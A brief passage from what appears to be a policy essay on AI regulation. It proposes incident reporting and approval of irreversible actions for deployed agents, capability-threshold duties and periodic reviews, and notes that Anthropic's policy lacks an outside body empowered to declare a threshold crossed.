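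A combined approach would apply incident reporting and approval for irreversible actions to agents already in use, and reserve the most expensive duties, such as protection against spies, for models beyond a threshold. Reviewers would measure total growth in capability at set dates, and sooner if a model too far exceeded the last one they had examined. Anthropic's policy already combines thresholds with regular reports, but it gives no outside body the power to declare a threshold crossed when the company does not.
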